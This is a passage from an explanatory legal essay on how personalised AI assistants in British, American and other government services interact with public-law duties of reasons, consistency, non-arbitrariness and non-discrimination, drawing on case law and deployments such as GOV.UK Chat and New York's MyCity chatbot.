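# Personalised AI assistants in government and the duty to treat people equally

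## How government assistants are personalised, and the duties that apply

An AI assistant in government is a program that answers questions, drafts text or carries out tasks in ordinary language on behalf of a public body. Public-facing assistants help members of the public, for example with questions about childcare support or passport renewal. Official-facing assistants help civil servants summarise files, look up rules and draft letters as they handle cases. In 2026 both the United Kingdom and the United States launched public-facing assistants that draw on guidance from across central government.

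Many assistants adapt to the person using them. Personalisation means any change in an assistant's output caused by who is using it, whether through a fact the person stated, a stored record, an earlier conversation or a guess from the person's wording. A shop or a streaming service can personalise more or less as it likes, but public law requires a government to explain its decisions, decide like cases alike, avoid arbitrary decisions and not discriminate. Personalisation can help an agency meet these duties and can lead it to break them, sometimes both in the same conversation.

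### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant is built around a language model, software that developers train on a very large body of text until it can predict which piece of text is likely to come next. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The developer or the agency adds ordinary software around the model. When a user sends a message, this software combines the agency's standing instructions, the conversation so far and, in many systems, relevant passages from approved documents into an input for the model. Finding those passages and supplying them as the basis of the answer is called retrieval. The model generates its reply from that input, a fragment at a time.

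The model usually stays the same for every user, and personalisation happens because the input differs. This matters for the law because a date of birth, a spelling mistake and a passing remark about a bad week all enter a language model as text, and any of them can change the reply. In a conventional program that calculates a benefit, by contrast, a programmer has to name every fact the program uses, so a claimant's spelling cannot affect the sum.

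Most assistants also choose each fragment partly at random, so a person who asks the same question twice may get different wordings. This variation makes personalisation harder to detect, but it is not itself personalisation, because nothing about the user has changed.

### Five things an assistant can adapt to

The simplest kind of personalisation responds to facts the user states. A woman who writes that she has just had a baby should get an answer about maternity pay and child benefits. If she adds that she is self-employed, the answer should change, because in Britain self-employed mothers claim a different payment from employees. She knows what she told the assistant and can correct it, but she has to know which facts matter. People who know the system well will mention more of the relevant facts.

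A government assistant can use case records so that people don't have to supply all their details themselves. An agency may already hold a person's earnings, address, past claims and medical evidence, and its software can include some of this in the model's input. The answer then fits the case more closely, but the person may not know which records the software used, or whether any of them are wrong.

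Memory is information from earlier conversations that the assistant stores and uses in later ones. It saves people from explaining themselves again each time, but it goes out of date. Someone who mentioned a partner in March and separated in June may still get answers meant for couples in September, and the screen may not show why. Memory can also include information that was never relevant to the case, such as an angry complaint about a previous official.

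An inferred trait is a characteristic, such as age or ethnicity, that the model guesses from how a person writes. This can happen without anyone designing it, because vocabulary, grammar and spelling are correlated with age, schooling and first language in training text. A model can reproduce those associations by changing the tone, level of detail or substance of its answers. Of the five kinds, this is the hardest to see from outside, because the user never stated the trait and no record shows that the software used it.

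The last kind of personalisation occurs in assistants that officials use. An official who works with an assistant every day gives it information about how they work, such as saved preferences, edited drafts and a standing request for short letters. If the software stores this information and supplies it to the model again, the assistant will produce drafts that suit that official. The official causes this change, but it affects claimants, who may receive a differently argued letter or a different recommendation depending on which official handles their file.

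An assistant can obtain the same fact in several ways. A claimant may state that she has a disability, her file may record it, or the model may infer it from a mention of step-free access. An agency will find it easier to defend relying on the first two, because it can show where the fact came from and the claimant can dispute it.

### What governments have deployed

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's general assistant, adapts mainly to what users tell it. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, started work on it in 2023. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the tool first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude. In two public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026). The unit added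 the tool to the GOV.UK phone app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people used it between those dates and asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

Trendall reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that May. To use the chat tool, they must opt in and sign in with One Login, the government's identity account. The most recent official accounts, from August 2026, still present the tool as a kind of trial. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes it as "experimental" and says it answers only from GOV.UK guidance. The unit's guidance page *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025, since updated) describes the app as a beta version. People without a smartphone can read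 the same guidance on the website but cannot ask the assistant questions there, though the unit has said it plans to explore a web version.

Officials describe the tool as personalised, in a fairly modest sense. In its published record of the system, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promises "more contextualised and personalised responses" based on the user's question. The government's launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), lists questions the tool should be able to handle, such as "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" The answer to the second half depends on facts about the person asking. Yet the Government Digital Service tells users not to share personal information, filters out what they share anyway, and states that the tool does not attempt to give advice. Presumably the tool accepts a circumstance,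 such as a new baby or an approaching retirement, but filters out names and reference numbers. The public does not always make that distinction. Beneath the launch announcement, readers posted questions about their own citizenship forms and visa accounts, as though they expected a caseworker to respond.

Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* cannot access data that people give to other government services, for instance in a passport application, according to the October 2025 version of its privacy notice, written for the test phase. It does keep its own conversations. One Login links a user's exchanges so that the user can resume them in a later session, and Government Digital Service stores them on its servers for 12 months even if the user clears the history from the phone. The notice mentions only the question and extracts of guidance as material for the model, so it is unclear how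 far an earlier session can affect a later answer, or whether the stored conversations amount to memory in the full sense.

A second British project would go much further. Tarre's *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK* (2026) reported that in late January 2026 Anthropic won a government selection process to build and pilot an assistant for jobseekers. Anthropic describes the system as "agentic", meaning that it guides a person through a process as well as answering questions. It would give personalised career advice, help people find training, direct them to the right service for their circumstances, and carry context over from one visit to the next. Use would be optional, and users could control what it stores and opt out at any time. According to Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*, the pilot was due to start later in 2026. Neither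 the company nor the department appears to have announced its start by early December, so the tailored advice and the memory are still only planned.

Letting users control what an assistant remembers is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it does less for equality. Two jobseekers with the same history and prospects may choose different settings, and the one who lets the assistant store everything may get better help. The kind of help will determine whether this is a fair result of a free choice or a penalty for being cautious with personal data.

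The American counterpart to GOV.UK Chat is America.gov, a website that President Trump launched on 29 September 2026, boasting that it turns "29,000 websites into one" (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). Google is a technology partner. Visitors can ask about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, in writing or by voice in English, Spanish or French, without an account or proof of identity (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). The service therefore can't use agency records to personalise its answers, except when visitors upload letters that agencies have sent them and ask about the contents. A letter refusing a benefit contains much of the case file, so an anonymous information service can still give answers about one person's case.

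At launch the site only gave information. Forms, applications and renewals are to follow from 2027, and one of Oberoi's examples is enrolment in Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people. Robles (2026) reported in *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* that an executive order the president signed at the launch requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. An agency cannot enrol people in Medicare without knowing who they are, so users will no longer be able to stay anonymous for those tasks.

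Other governments' assistants are at different stages. Singapore was testing a chatbot for official information in August 2026, and its technology agency and Public Service Division stressed that the chatbot would not replace helplines or the officers who speak with the public, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). Ukraine's Diia.AI does more than provide information, and the Government Digital Service named it as the inspiration for its experiments with simple transactions inside GOV.UK Chat.

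Assistants for officials attract less publicity, though they are more directly involved in decisions. One British plan shows how they might use case records. On 20 November 2026 the government announced a 12-month partnership in which its Incubator for AI, a team of engineers in central government, will build tools with the Liverpool City Region for 16- to 24-year-olds who are out of work and education or at risk of becoming so. The partners will explore how to combine information held by different public services so that local advisers can see earlier who needs help. Work starts in January 2027, but the partners must have data-sharing agreements and privacy assessments in place before they handle personal information. The Cabinet Office promises in *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) that trained professionals will always make the decisions about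 a young person's support. The tool may still lead to an earlier or later offer of help for a young person who never uses it or even hears of it.

### Four duties

Public law governs how the state uses its powers. It varies from country to country, and courts apply complex tests, but four duties recur. They bind most firmly when an agency makes a decision about a person, and apply less clearly when it only gives general information.

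The duty to give reasons requires a public body to explain a decision clearly enough for the person affected to understand it and judge whether to contest it. In the United Kingdom, this duty comes from particular statutes and from judge-made rules of fairness, which together do not cover every decision. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies act, requires brief grounds for most refusals of written requests. Personalisation makes the duty harder to meet when something outside the stated reasons has affected the result. If a remark stored in the assistant's memory swayed a draft towards refusal and the letter cites only a regulation, the claimant has not been given the real reason.

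Consistency means that a public body decides similar cases the same way unless it has a good reason to depart from what it did before. English courts treat this as part of public bodies' general duty to act rationally, and American courts draw it from the Administrative Procedure Act. The duty concerns substance more than form, so letters in Welsh and English, or a long explanation and a short one, can be consistent if both convey the same entitlement and the same way to claim it.

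A decision is arbitrary if it lacks an adequate, relevant reason that can be traced to the governing rule and the facts. The prohibition on arbitrary decisions comes from the same American statute, which requires courts to set aside "arbitrary" and "capricious" agency action, and from the English courts' power to strike down irrational decisions. An agency can be consistent and still act arbitrarily, for example by refusing every applicant whose surname begins with M. With a language model, the risk is that an official receives a fluent recommendation but cannot tell which facts produced it.

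The duty not to discriminate forbids public bodies from treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. It comes mainly from the Equality Act 2010 in Britain, and from the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and civil rights statutes in the United States. British law also forbids indirect discrimination, where a rule or practice applies to everyone but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without justification. An assistant that gives less detailed answers to people who write in broken English could be indirectly discriminatory, even if its designers never thought about ethnicity. The Equality Act also requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people, so an agency that refused all personalisation could break the law too.

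Equal treatment combines the second and fourth of these concerns. It means treating like cases alike and treating cases differently only for a reason the law allows.

### One benefit, two claimants

Part of a benefits official's job is to attend to each claimant's circumstances. In a written answer of 1 September 2026, published as UK Parliament's *Unemployment* (2026), the minister Andrew Western said that the Department for Work and Pensions wants its work coaches, who help claimants towards employment, to be able to give "tailored support". The law often requires such attention too. Suppose two people on Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people, miss a compulsory appointment on the same morning. Each had a sick child at home and nobody else to look after the child. The department may cut a claimant's payment for this only if the claimant had no good reason, so an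 official has to find out what happened in each case. Cutting the payment after every missed appointment would be quick and uniform, but it would be unlawful. Once the official has established the same facts in both cases, however, the two claimants should get the same result.

The same official could use an assistant that summarises each file and drafts a recommendation. One claimant has sent three fluent paragraphs, and the other has sent "kid sick couldnt come". If the assistant prompts the official to ask the second claimant whether anyone else could have stayed with the child, its adaptation to the person serves the law because it fills a gap in the facts. If it describes the first account as credible and the second as vague, and its recommendations differ as a result, the way the claimants write affects how much money they receive.

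The official's own habits can produce the same split. One official accepts most explanations, and the stored drafts reflect this. A colleague who has spent months deleting sympathetic sentences now receives drafts without them. Officials differed in this way long before language models. An assistant that held everyone to the same guidance might narrow the gap, but one that learns from each official separately will tend to preserve it, and will write both sets of letters in the same assured official style.

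This can happen without anyone meaning harm. Each letter might look sound on its own, with a rule, some facts and a conclusion. The fault appears only when someone compares the two files, and the claimant who lost money will normally never see the other file.

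## Deciding whether an answer is information, advice or a decision

A claimant who thinks an assistant has treated her worse than someone else has many more legal options if an agency has decided her case than if it has only told her about the rules. Anyone who builds, buys or approves an assistant therefore has to work out whether each output is information, advice or a decision, because one conversation can contain more than one of these. The British government's sample question about Pension Credit, for example, covers both what the benefit is and whether the user would get it.

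### Five kinds of output

General information sets out a rule or procedure without applying it to anyone. For example, the statement that Pension Credit tops up the income of poorer pensioners means the same whoever reads it. The agency's main job is to keep such information accurate and easy to understand.

Tailored advice applies the rule to facts about the user, whether those facts came from the user's message, a stored record or a guess. The test for telling advice from information is whether the same sentence would hold for a stranger. "You must claim within three months" would, but "you have left it too late" might not. The second sentence is still advice if the assistant adds "you may wish to check". People act on this advice, so an agency should know which facts produced it and make sure that people with the same facts get the same advice in substance.

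A recommendation to an official concerns a claimant but goes to the person who can decide her case. It may be a draft refusal, a risk score, a suggested order for opening files, or a summary that describes one account as credible and another as vague. The claimant may never see it. Her rights apply to the decision that follows, and they give her little protection if the official signs whatever the software produces.

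Some assistants act for the user, for instance by filing a form, reporting a change of address or withdrawing a claim. Such an act can start or end a legal right. A claim filed in July instead of June may cost the user a month's money, and a wrong figure for earnings may lead to an overpayment and a suspicion of fraud. The agency should show the user exactly what the assistant is about to submit, get the user's agreement and provide a copy. Responsibility for such acts is still unsettled. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gave companies until 20 November 2026 to submit evidence on AI agents. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one theme of the call for evidence was who counts as the controller, the party legally responsible for how an agent uses personal data.

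A decision settles what a person is entitled to or must do, unless someone overturns it. Awards, refusals and penalties are decisions, and the duties to give reasons, be consistent, and avoid arbitrariness and discrimination apply to them in full.

An agency that cannot tell which of two categories an output belongs to should apply the safeguards for the more serious one. It should also review the classification whenever it adds a feature. For example, if it connects an information service to case records, the service will start to give advice even though the guidance pages are the same.

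### When words on a screen amount to a decision

In *Case 1*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and lawyers from nine other legal systems considered an imaginary restaurant owner who applies online for a €5,000 pandemic bonus. The website blocks her form and displays a message that she is not eligible, with no explanation. When she asks the responsible office, it replies that the block amounts to a formal denial. None of the contributors thought an agency could escape review by attributing the decision to the algorithm.

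Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer, who wrote the German answer, examined most closely whether the message was a decision. Under German law, a decision must contain a binding determination of someone's rights, and "You are not eligible" could be just a statement of fact, with the decision still to come. They concluded that it was a decision because the office had made clear that it would not decide separately. The same words would have been information if an official had still been going to consider the application.

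Louise Verboeket and Jacobine van den Brink describe a Dutch case in which a man applying for pandemic support in 2020 saw an on-screen message that his housing costs were too low, and could not complete the form. The authority argued that his screenshot was not a decision. In May 2022 the District Court of Amsterdam disagreed, because the message denied his application, gave the reason and was meant to have a legal consequence. He could therefore object and appeal.

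In Australia, by contrast, a letter that appears to announce a decision may not be one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official used a computer template to produce a letter offering to settle a debt for a lump sum that included interest. The taxpayer paid, but the tax office then maintained that nobody had decided to waive the remaining interest. A majority of the Full Federal Court agreed, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the official had never gone through the mental process. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the law had to adapt to automated systems in which no such mental process occurs.

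Kerr's objection has grown stronger since language models began drafting official letters. The Amsterdam court considered the message's effect on the applicant, while the Australian majority considered whether an official had reached a conclusion. Under the Australian approach, the less thought an agency's staff give to a letter, the less bound the agency may be by it. Parliament can avoid this by providing that a computer's output counts as an official's decision, as some Australian statutes do, but someone must foresee which outputs need the provision.

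### GOV.UK Chat and the missing appeal route

The Government Digital Service states, under the appeals and review heading of its published record of GOV.UK Chat, "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool", and adds that the tool only summarises guidance. Each answer links to its source pages, which the user is supposed to check. A second pass through a language model is meant to catch any advice before the user sees the answer.

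This is mostly right as a statement about formal decisions. The tool does not refuse claims. A user who receives a discouraging answer can still apply, and the department that handles the claim will look at the evidence itself. If the department refuses the claim, the claimant can usually appeal. A tribunal that heard appeals against chatbot answers would have little to decide, because setting an answer aside would not award anyone any money. People also cannot appeal against ordinary web pages, which can mislead them too.

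A later decision can correct a wrong answer only if the person applies. In *AI in UK Public Services*, Chichet accepts that GOV.UK Chat does not decide entitlement, but argues that public information affects whether someone applies, delays or gives up partway. Someone who wrongly believes she is ineligible will not claim, so she will get no decision and no right of appeal. Chichet also cites reported accuracy of 76% in early tests and 90% in later ones. If one answer in ten was still flawed when the tool was added to the app, the 15,000 questions people asked before its official launch would have produced about 1,500 flawed answers. Many of the flaws were probably minor, but some people may have lost money without finding out.

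The word "assisted" is harder to defend. Elsewhere in the same record, the Government Digital Service describes answers that help people find guidance for their own circumstances. Someone choosing whether to claim is making a decision, and the tool is meant to help with it. The Service presumably meant decisions by officials. It also wrote the record in October 2025 for a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, so the statement should not automatically apply to a version that completes transactions.

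An information tool therefore needs a way to remedy wrong answers, but not a tribunal. A user should be able to get an answer from a person. If she then makes a claim, the agency should be able to date it from her original question, because otherwise she may lose money even if the agency apologises.

### The legal triggers in December 2026

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for explicit consent, contracts, and laws that authorise the decision and provide safeguards. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for agencies to avoid the article by having a person sign off on software's recommendations. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company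 that calculated how likely people were to repay, and a lender that turned a woman down. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if officials at a benefits agency almost always follow a software recommendation, that recommendation could be the decision, even though an official signs the letter.

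In the United Kingdom, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced Article 22. Its provisions on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision uses personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect, the agency must inform the person, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A stricter rule remains for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. An agency can let software alone decide on such data only with explicit consent, or with both a legal basis for the decision and a substantial public interest.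 Disability benefits depend on health data, so the stricter rule will usually apply to them.

The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, but agencies must consider how far a decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers may add detail by regulation. In its draft guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO warns that organisations that misidentify the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point. Two of its examples help show when the rules would cover a government assistant. They usually won't cover using generative AI to summarise a meeting. They do cover hospital software that ranks incoming patients by urgency if it sets the order of treatment without meaningful human involvement, even though it doesn't refuse anyone care.

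A summary of GOV.UK pages is closer to the meeting notes. An assistant that showed the claim form only to users it considered eligible would be closer to the hospital software. An assistant that says "you do not qualify" but leaves the form available falls between the two. The British rules probably do not treat that as a decision, but the point remains open. Comments on the draft closed on 29 May, according to the ICO's consultation notice (2026). *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the regulator's report on online advertising published on 13 November, still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

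The EU's AI Act applies a different test. It classes as high-risk any system that public authorities intend to use "to evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits and services". This wording does not require a decision, so a chatbot built to tell people whether they qualify may be covered even if an official decides every claim. The word "essential" narrows the category. Leonardo Parona, who wrote the EU answer in Zußner and Wang, thought the restaurant owner's bonus fell outside it. The duties for this category were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

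In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. It classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a human is involved in the process. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. A recommendation on a benefit claim fits this definition easily, but a chatbot's advice to a member of the public fits less well, since the government may never make a decision based on it. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, and a claimant cannot ordinarily enforce it in court.

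### Who bears the loss when advice is wrong

In the United States, a person who follows wrong government advice usually bears the loss. The leading modern case is *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). An agent of the government's crop insurer told a wheat farmer that his whole crop qualified for cover, but part of it was reseeded wheat, which the regulations excluded. After the crop failed, the Supreme Court ruled that the agent's statement did not bind the insurer.

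The Court went further in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a Navy welder who had retired because of poor eyesight, drove a school bus part-time. He asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The office relied on a repealed rule and gave him an outdated official form from 1981. Richmond worked overtime, earned too much under the new rule and lost six months' payments, worth $3,993. He argued estoppel, the principle that stops someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The Court held that the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as a statute authorises, so an official's mistake could not entitle him to the payments. It left open whether estoppel could ever work against the government in other kinds of case.

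The Court also worried that agencies might restrict the free information they give the public if they had to pay for mistaken advice. This is a serious argument, since most people are better off with help that is usually right than with none. But accepting it leaves the loss with the person who had the least chance of spotting the mistake. Richmond asked twice, as a careful person should. An assistant that retrieves a superseded page makes the same error as his personnel office, possibly for thousands of people before anyone notices.

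English law is more generous in principle. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, a court can hold a public body to a promise that was clear, unambiguous and without relevant qualification, unless a sufficient public interest justifies breaking it. The person must normally have disclosed all the relevant facts. A warning that answers may be inaccurate is an obvious qualification. Courts also will not generally make an agency pay a benefit that the legislation forbids. The doctrine is much less help to people who were told they do not qualify, because that answer contains no promise.

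The American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky have studied this problem in automated legal guidance, including the US tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks users questions before giving an answer. They argue that agencies present complicated law as though it were simple, which they call "simplexity", and that taxpayers follow the answer although they cannot hold the agency to it. Richer taxpayers can pay an adviser to explain the exceptions, while everyone else may get only the simplified version, so a free service meant to widen access can also preserve inequality.

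New York City's MyCity chatbot had a more basic problem, which was that its answers were often wrong. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners, promising trusted information from more than 2,000 web pages. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes answers stating that employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Anyone who followed these answers could have broken the law. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and the bot answered no. When reporters asked the bot the same question twice, word for word, both answers differed sharply from the one the lawyer got.

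The city responded by telling visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. Reporters then asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it replied that they could. Such a disclaimer may protect a city in court, but it does little for a shopkeeper who used the site because she could not afford a lawyer. A reply that a particular employer may keep the tips is still tailored advice, even with a disclaimer on the page.

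At a panel discussion in March 2024, the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. "That can't happen to government," Kim said. A Canadian tribunal had ordered the airline to compensate the customer. Kim was right in one sense, because a government agency that made the same mistake would often have had a better defence. The city had taken down its own chatbot, MyCity, by 4 February 2026, for reasons other than liability. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and included it in his budget savings. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

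### Two eligible people and one wrong answer

Suppose two women in their seventies live alone on the same small pension, with £17,000 each in savings. Both qualify for Pension Credit, which has no savings limit. One gives a government chatbot her figures and asks about Pension Credit by name. The chatbot retrieves the right guidance, and she applies. The other gives the same figures but writes "pension not enough can i get help". The chatbot retrieves a page about Universal Credit, which has a savings limit of £16,000, and replies that she has too much money to qualify. She does not apply, and learns of the mistake from a neighbour fourteen months later.

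In the United States, the nearest equivalent is Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for older and disabled people with little money. Suppose the chatbot has counted a vehicle that the SSI rules exclude. The closest precedent for such an error is *Schweiker v. Hansen*, which the Social Security Administration (SSA) republished as *SSR 81-29c* (1981). In June 1974, in a meeting of about 15 minutes, an SSA representative wrongly told a woman that she could not get a benefit for mothers. He also ignored an instruction in the agency's manual to recommend a written application to anyone in doubt. She left without applying. She learned of the mistake in 1975 and applied, and the agency paid her the statutory maximum of 12 months' arrears. She sued for payments for an earlier period and lost. The Supreme Court held that the official's errors fell far short of what might bind the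 government, and noted that she could have corrected her failure to apply at any time.

That last point assumes that a person has some reason to doubt what an official told her. The Court also worried about holding the government to every mistake by the hundreds of employees who answered spoken questions. A chatbot's operator, however, can store every exchange and find others who received the same wrong answer. Judges can do little with this difference while *Richmond* remains the law.

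But Congress has made an exception that could help her. Under the SSA regulation *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation*, the agency can treat someone as having applied on the day it misinformed them. A parallel SSA rule covers SSI. The agency's manual, *Misinformation* (2023), tells staff to resolve the issue in the claimant's favour unless there is reasonable doubt or clear contrary evidence. Claimants can appeal against the result. General information on the agency's website does not count, but material specific to the person's case can, so it helps the woman to show that she received tailored advice.

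She would still face two obstacles. First, the misinformation has to come from an SSA employee, and a chatbot is not one in any ordinary sense. She could argue that the employees who ran it gave the answer through it, but the rule long predates such systems and does not mention them. If she had used a government-wide service such as America.gov, the agency could also argue that information from other government bodies normally falls outside the rule. Second, she would need evidence beyond her own account, so she should save the conversation or ask for the stored copy.

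A constitutional claim looks weaker. Catherine Sharkey and Caterina Barrena Hyneman, who wrote the American answer in Zußner and Wang, thought that the restaurant owner might have a right to be told why she was refused. But they doubted that she could show the injury that federal courts require, because a court had dismissed a similar case about a pandemic payment and a computer error. Unlike the restaurant owner, who received a formal denial, the woman who never applied has no final agency action to challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act. The federal statute on government negligence also excludes claims for misrepresentation.

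In the United Kingdom, she should claim Pension Credit at once. The department can backdate it by up to three months, so she would still lose about eleven months of payments. The social security tribunal cannot help her recover them because it hears appeals against decisions, and she has no decision to appeal. Judicial review is possible but difficult. Gordon Anthony, who wrote the British answer to the restaurant owner's case, thought she would have strong grounds because the refusal was arbitrary and came without reasons. But a court would first have to accept that a chatbot's answer to someone who had not applied was reviewable, and the usual three-month limit for starting a case has passed. She could also argue that the answer was a significant automated decision under the 2025 Act, but the claim form was available to her throughout.

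The other woman's success gives her a better argument about equal treatment. The two had the same income and savings, and knowing a benefit's name makes no legal difference. If people with limited English often receive the wrong answer, she may have a claim for indirect discrimination, though she would need evidence about other users that only the agency is likely to hold. Her most realistic option is to complain of maladministration. The department can make a discretionary payment, and if it refuses, her MP can refer the case to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who can recommend compensation but cannot order it.

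## Deciding which differences in treatment are lawful

The two women with £17,000 in savings were in the same circumstances but got different answers, and no rule explained the difference. Few cases are that clear. For example, an assistant might give one claimant shorter sentences than another, remind only some people about a deadline, or ask one applicant for a bank statement and accept another's statement without one. Whether such a difference is lawful depends partly on general public law, which limits inconsistent and arbitrary treatment, and partly on discrimination law, which protects particular groups. Both also limit how far an agency may treat everyone identically.

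### Like cases and unexplained differences

American courts mainly ask whether an agency can explain what it did. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the federal road safety agency's decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had concluded that most manufacturers would fit belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Court set the decision aside because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. It held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. The agency must also show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Congress did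 not intend anyone to consider spelling in a benefit claim, so a refusal based on a spelling mistake would fail this test if the claimant could prove that the mistake was the reason.

The same reasoning applies when an agency treats two similar cases differently. In *Independent Petroleum Association v. Babbitt* (1996), a dispute about royalties on gas contracts, the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency needs a legitimate reason to treat similar cases differently. The rule helps companies that follow their regulator and know how it treated their competitors, but it helps someone refused a disability benefit less, because a court normally asks only whether substantial evidence in that person's own file supports the refusal.

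English courts often start from the agency's own policy. In *Mandalia v Home Secretary* (2015), an Indian student who wanted to extend her stay had to show that she had held enough money for 28 consecutive days, but her bank statements covered only 22. Officials refused her without asking for the rest, although an internal instruction required them to ask in such cases. The Supreme Court held the refusal unlawful because a public body must follow its policy unless it has a good reason not to. The student could rely on the instruction even though she had not known about it when she applied. An assistant that prompts officials to chase missing documents in some files but not others could therefore put an agency in breach of its own policy.

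A claimant who can show only that somebody else was treated better is in a weaker position. In *R (Gallaher Group) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), several companies had settled an investigation into tobacco prices and paid reduced fines. The regulator had assured one of them that it would benefit if other companies appealed successfully. When they did, the regulator repaid that company's fine but refused to repay Gallaher and Somerfield, which had settled without any assurance. The Supreme Court held that English law does not recognise equal treatment as a separate ground of review. Unequal treatment can help to show that a decision was irrational, but this refusal was rational because the assurance had been a mistake and the regulator did not have to repeat it at public expense.

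In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, the UK Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) separates the values behind public law from the principles that courts enforce. He classes consistency as a value, citing a 2019 judgment that people should be treated uniformly "unless there is some valid reason to treat them differently". So in England someone who complains of unequal treatment usually has to present the complaint as irrationality, breach of policy or discrimination.

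EU law treats equality as a general principle that a claimant can rely on directly. Public bodies must not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations in the same way, unless they can justify it objectively. However, a claimant cannot use the principle to demand something that another person received unlawfully. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a right to have one's affairs handled impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time, which includes a right to be heard before an adverse measure and to see one's file. Its wording covers only the EU's own institutions. National authorities must respect equal treatment when they apply EU law, but many benefits are based only on national law, and people claiming those benefits depend on their own country's constitution.

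### Too little individual attention

When a statute gives an official a choice, treating everyone the same can be unlawful. The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). The Board of Trade could make grants towards new industrial equipment, and its policy was to refuse them for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy because a department that handles many applications needs one. However, officials had to remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An official who never listens fetters the discretion, which means applying a rule so rigidly that nobody exercises the judgment the statute requires.

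American law strikes a similar balance. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Social Security Administration use a table of age, education and work experience to decide whether suitable jobs existed for a disability claimant. Claimants could still bring evidence that the table did not apply to them.

An assistant used by officials can cause fettering without refusing anything. Suppose that, under the guidance, officials should "normally" reject late applications, but the assistant writes in its summary that an application is late and must be rejected. An official who trusts the summary will not look at the applicant's reason for being late. The assistant has to keep the word "normally" and show the official anything the applicant has said that might justify an exception. This does not apply where the statute leaves officials no choice. For example, they cannot waive the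 qualifying age for Pension Credit.

### *Johnson* and the second pay packet

Legislation can also be too rigid, particularly when officials have designed it to suit a computer. Four working single mothers brought the claims in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), which reached the Court of Appeal. One of them, Danielle Johnson, earned £472 a month serving school dinners. Universal Credit is assessed in monthly periods starting on the date of the claim, and software reduces each award according to the wages the employer reports for that period. Johnson claimed on 31 August 2017, after Jobcentre staff told her to fill in the form there and then. Each of her assessment periods therefore ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next.

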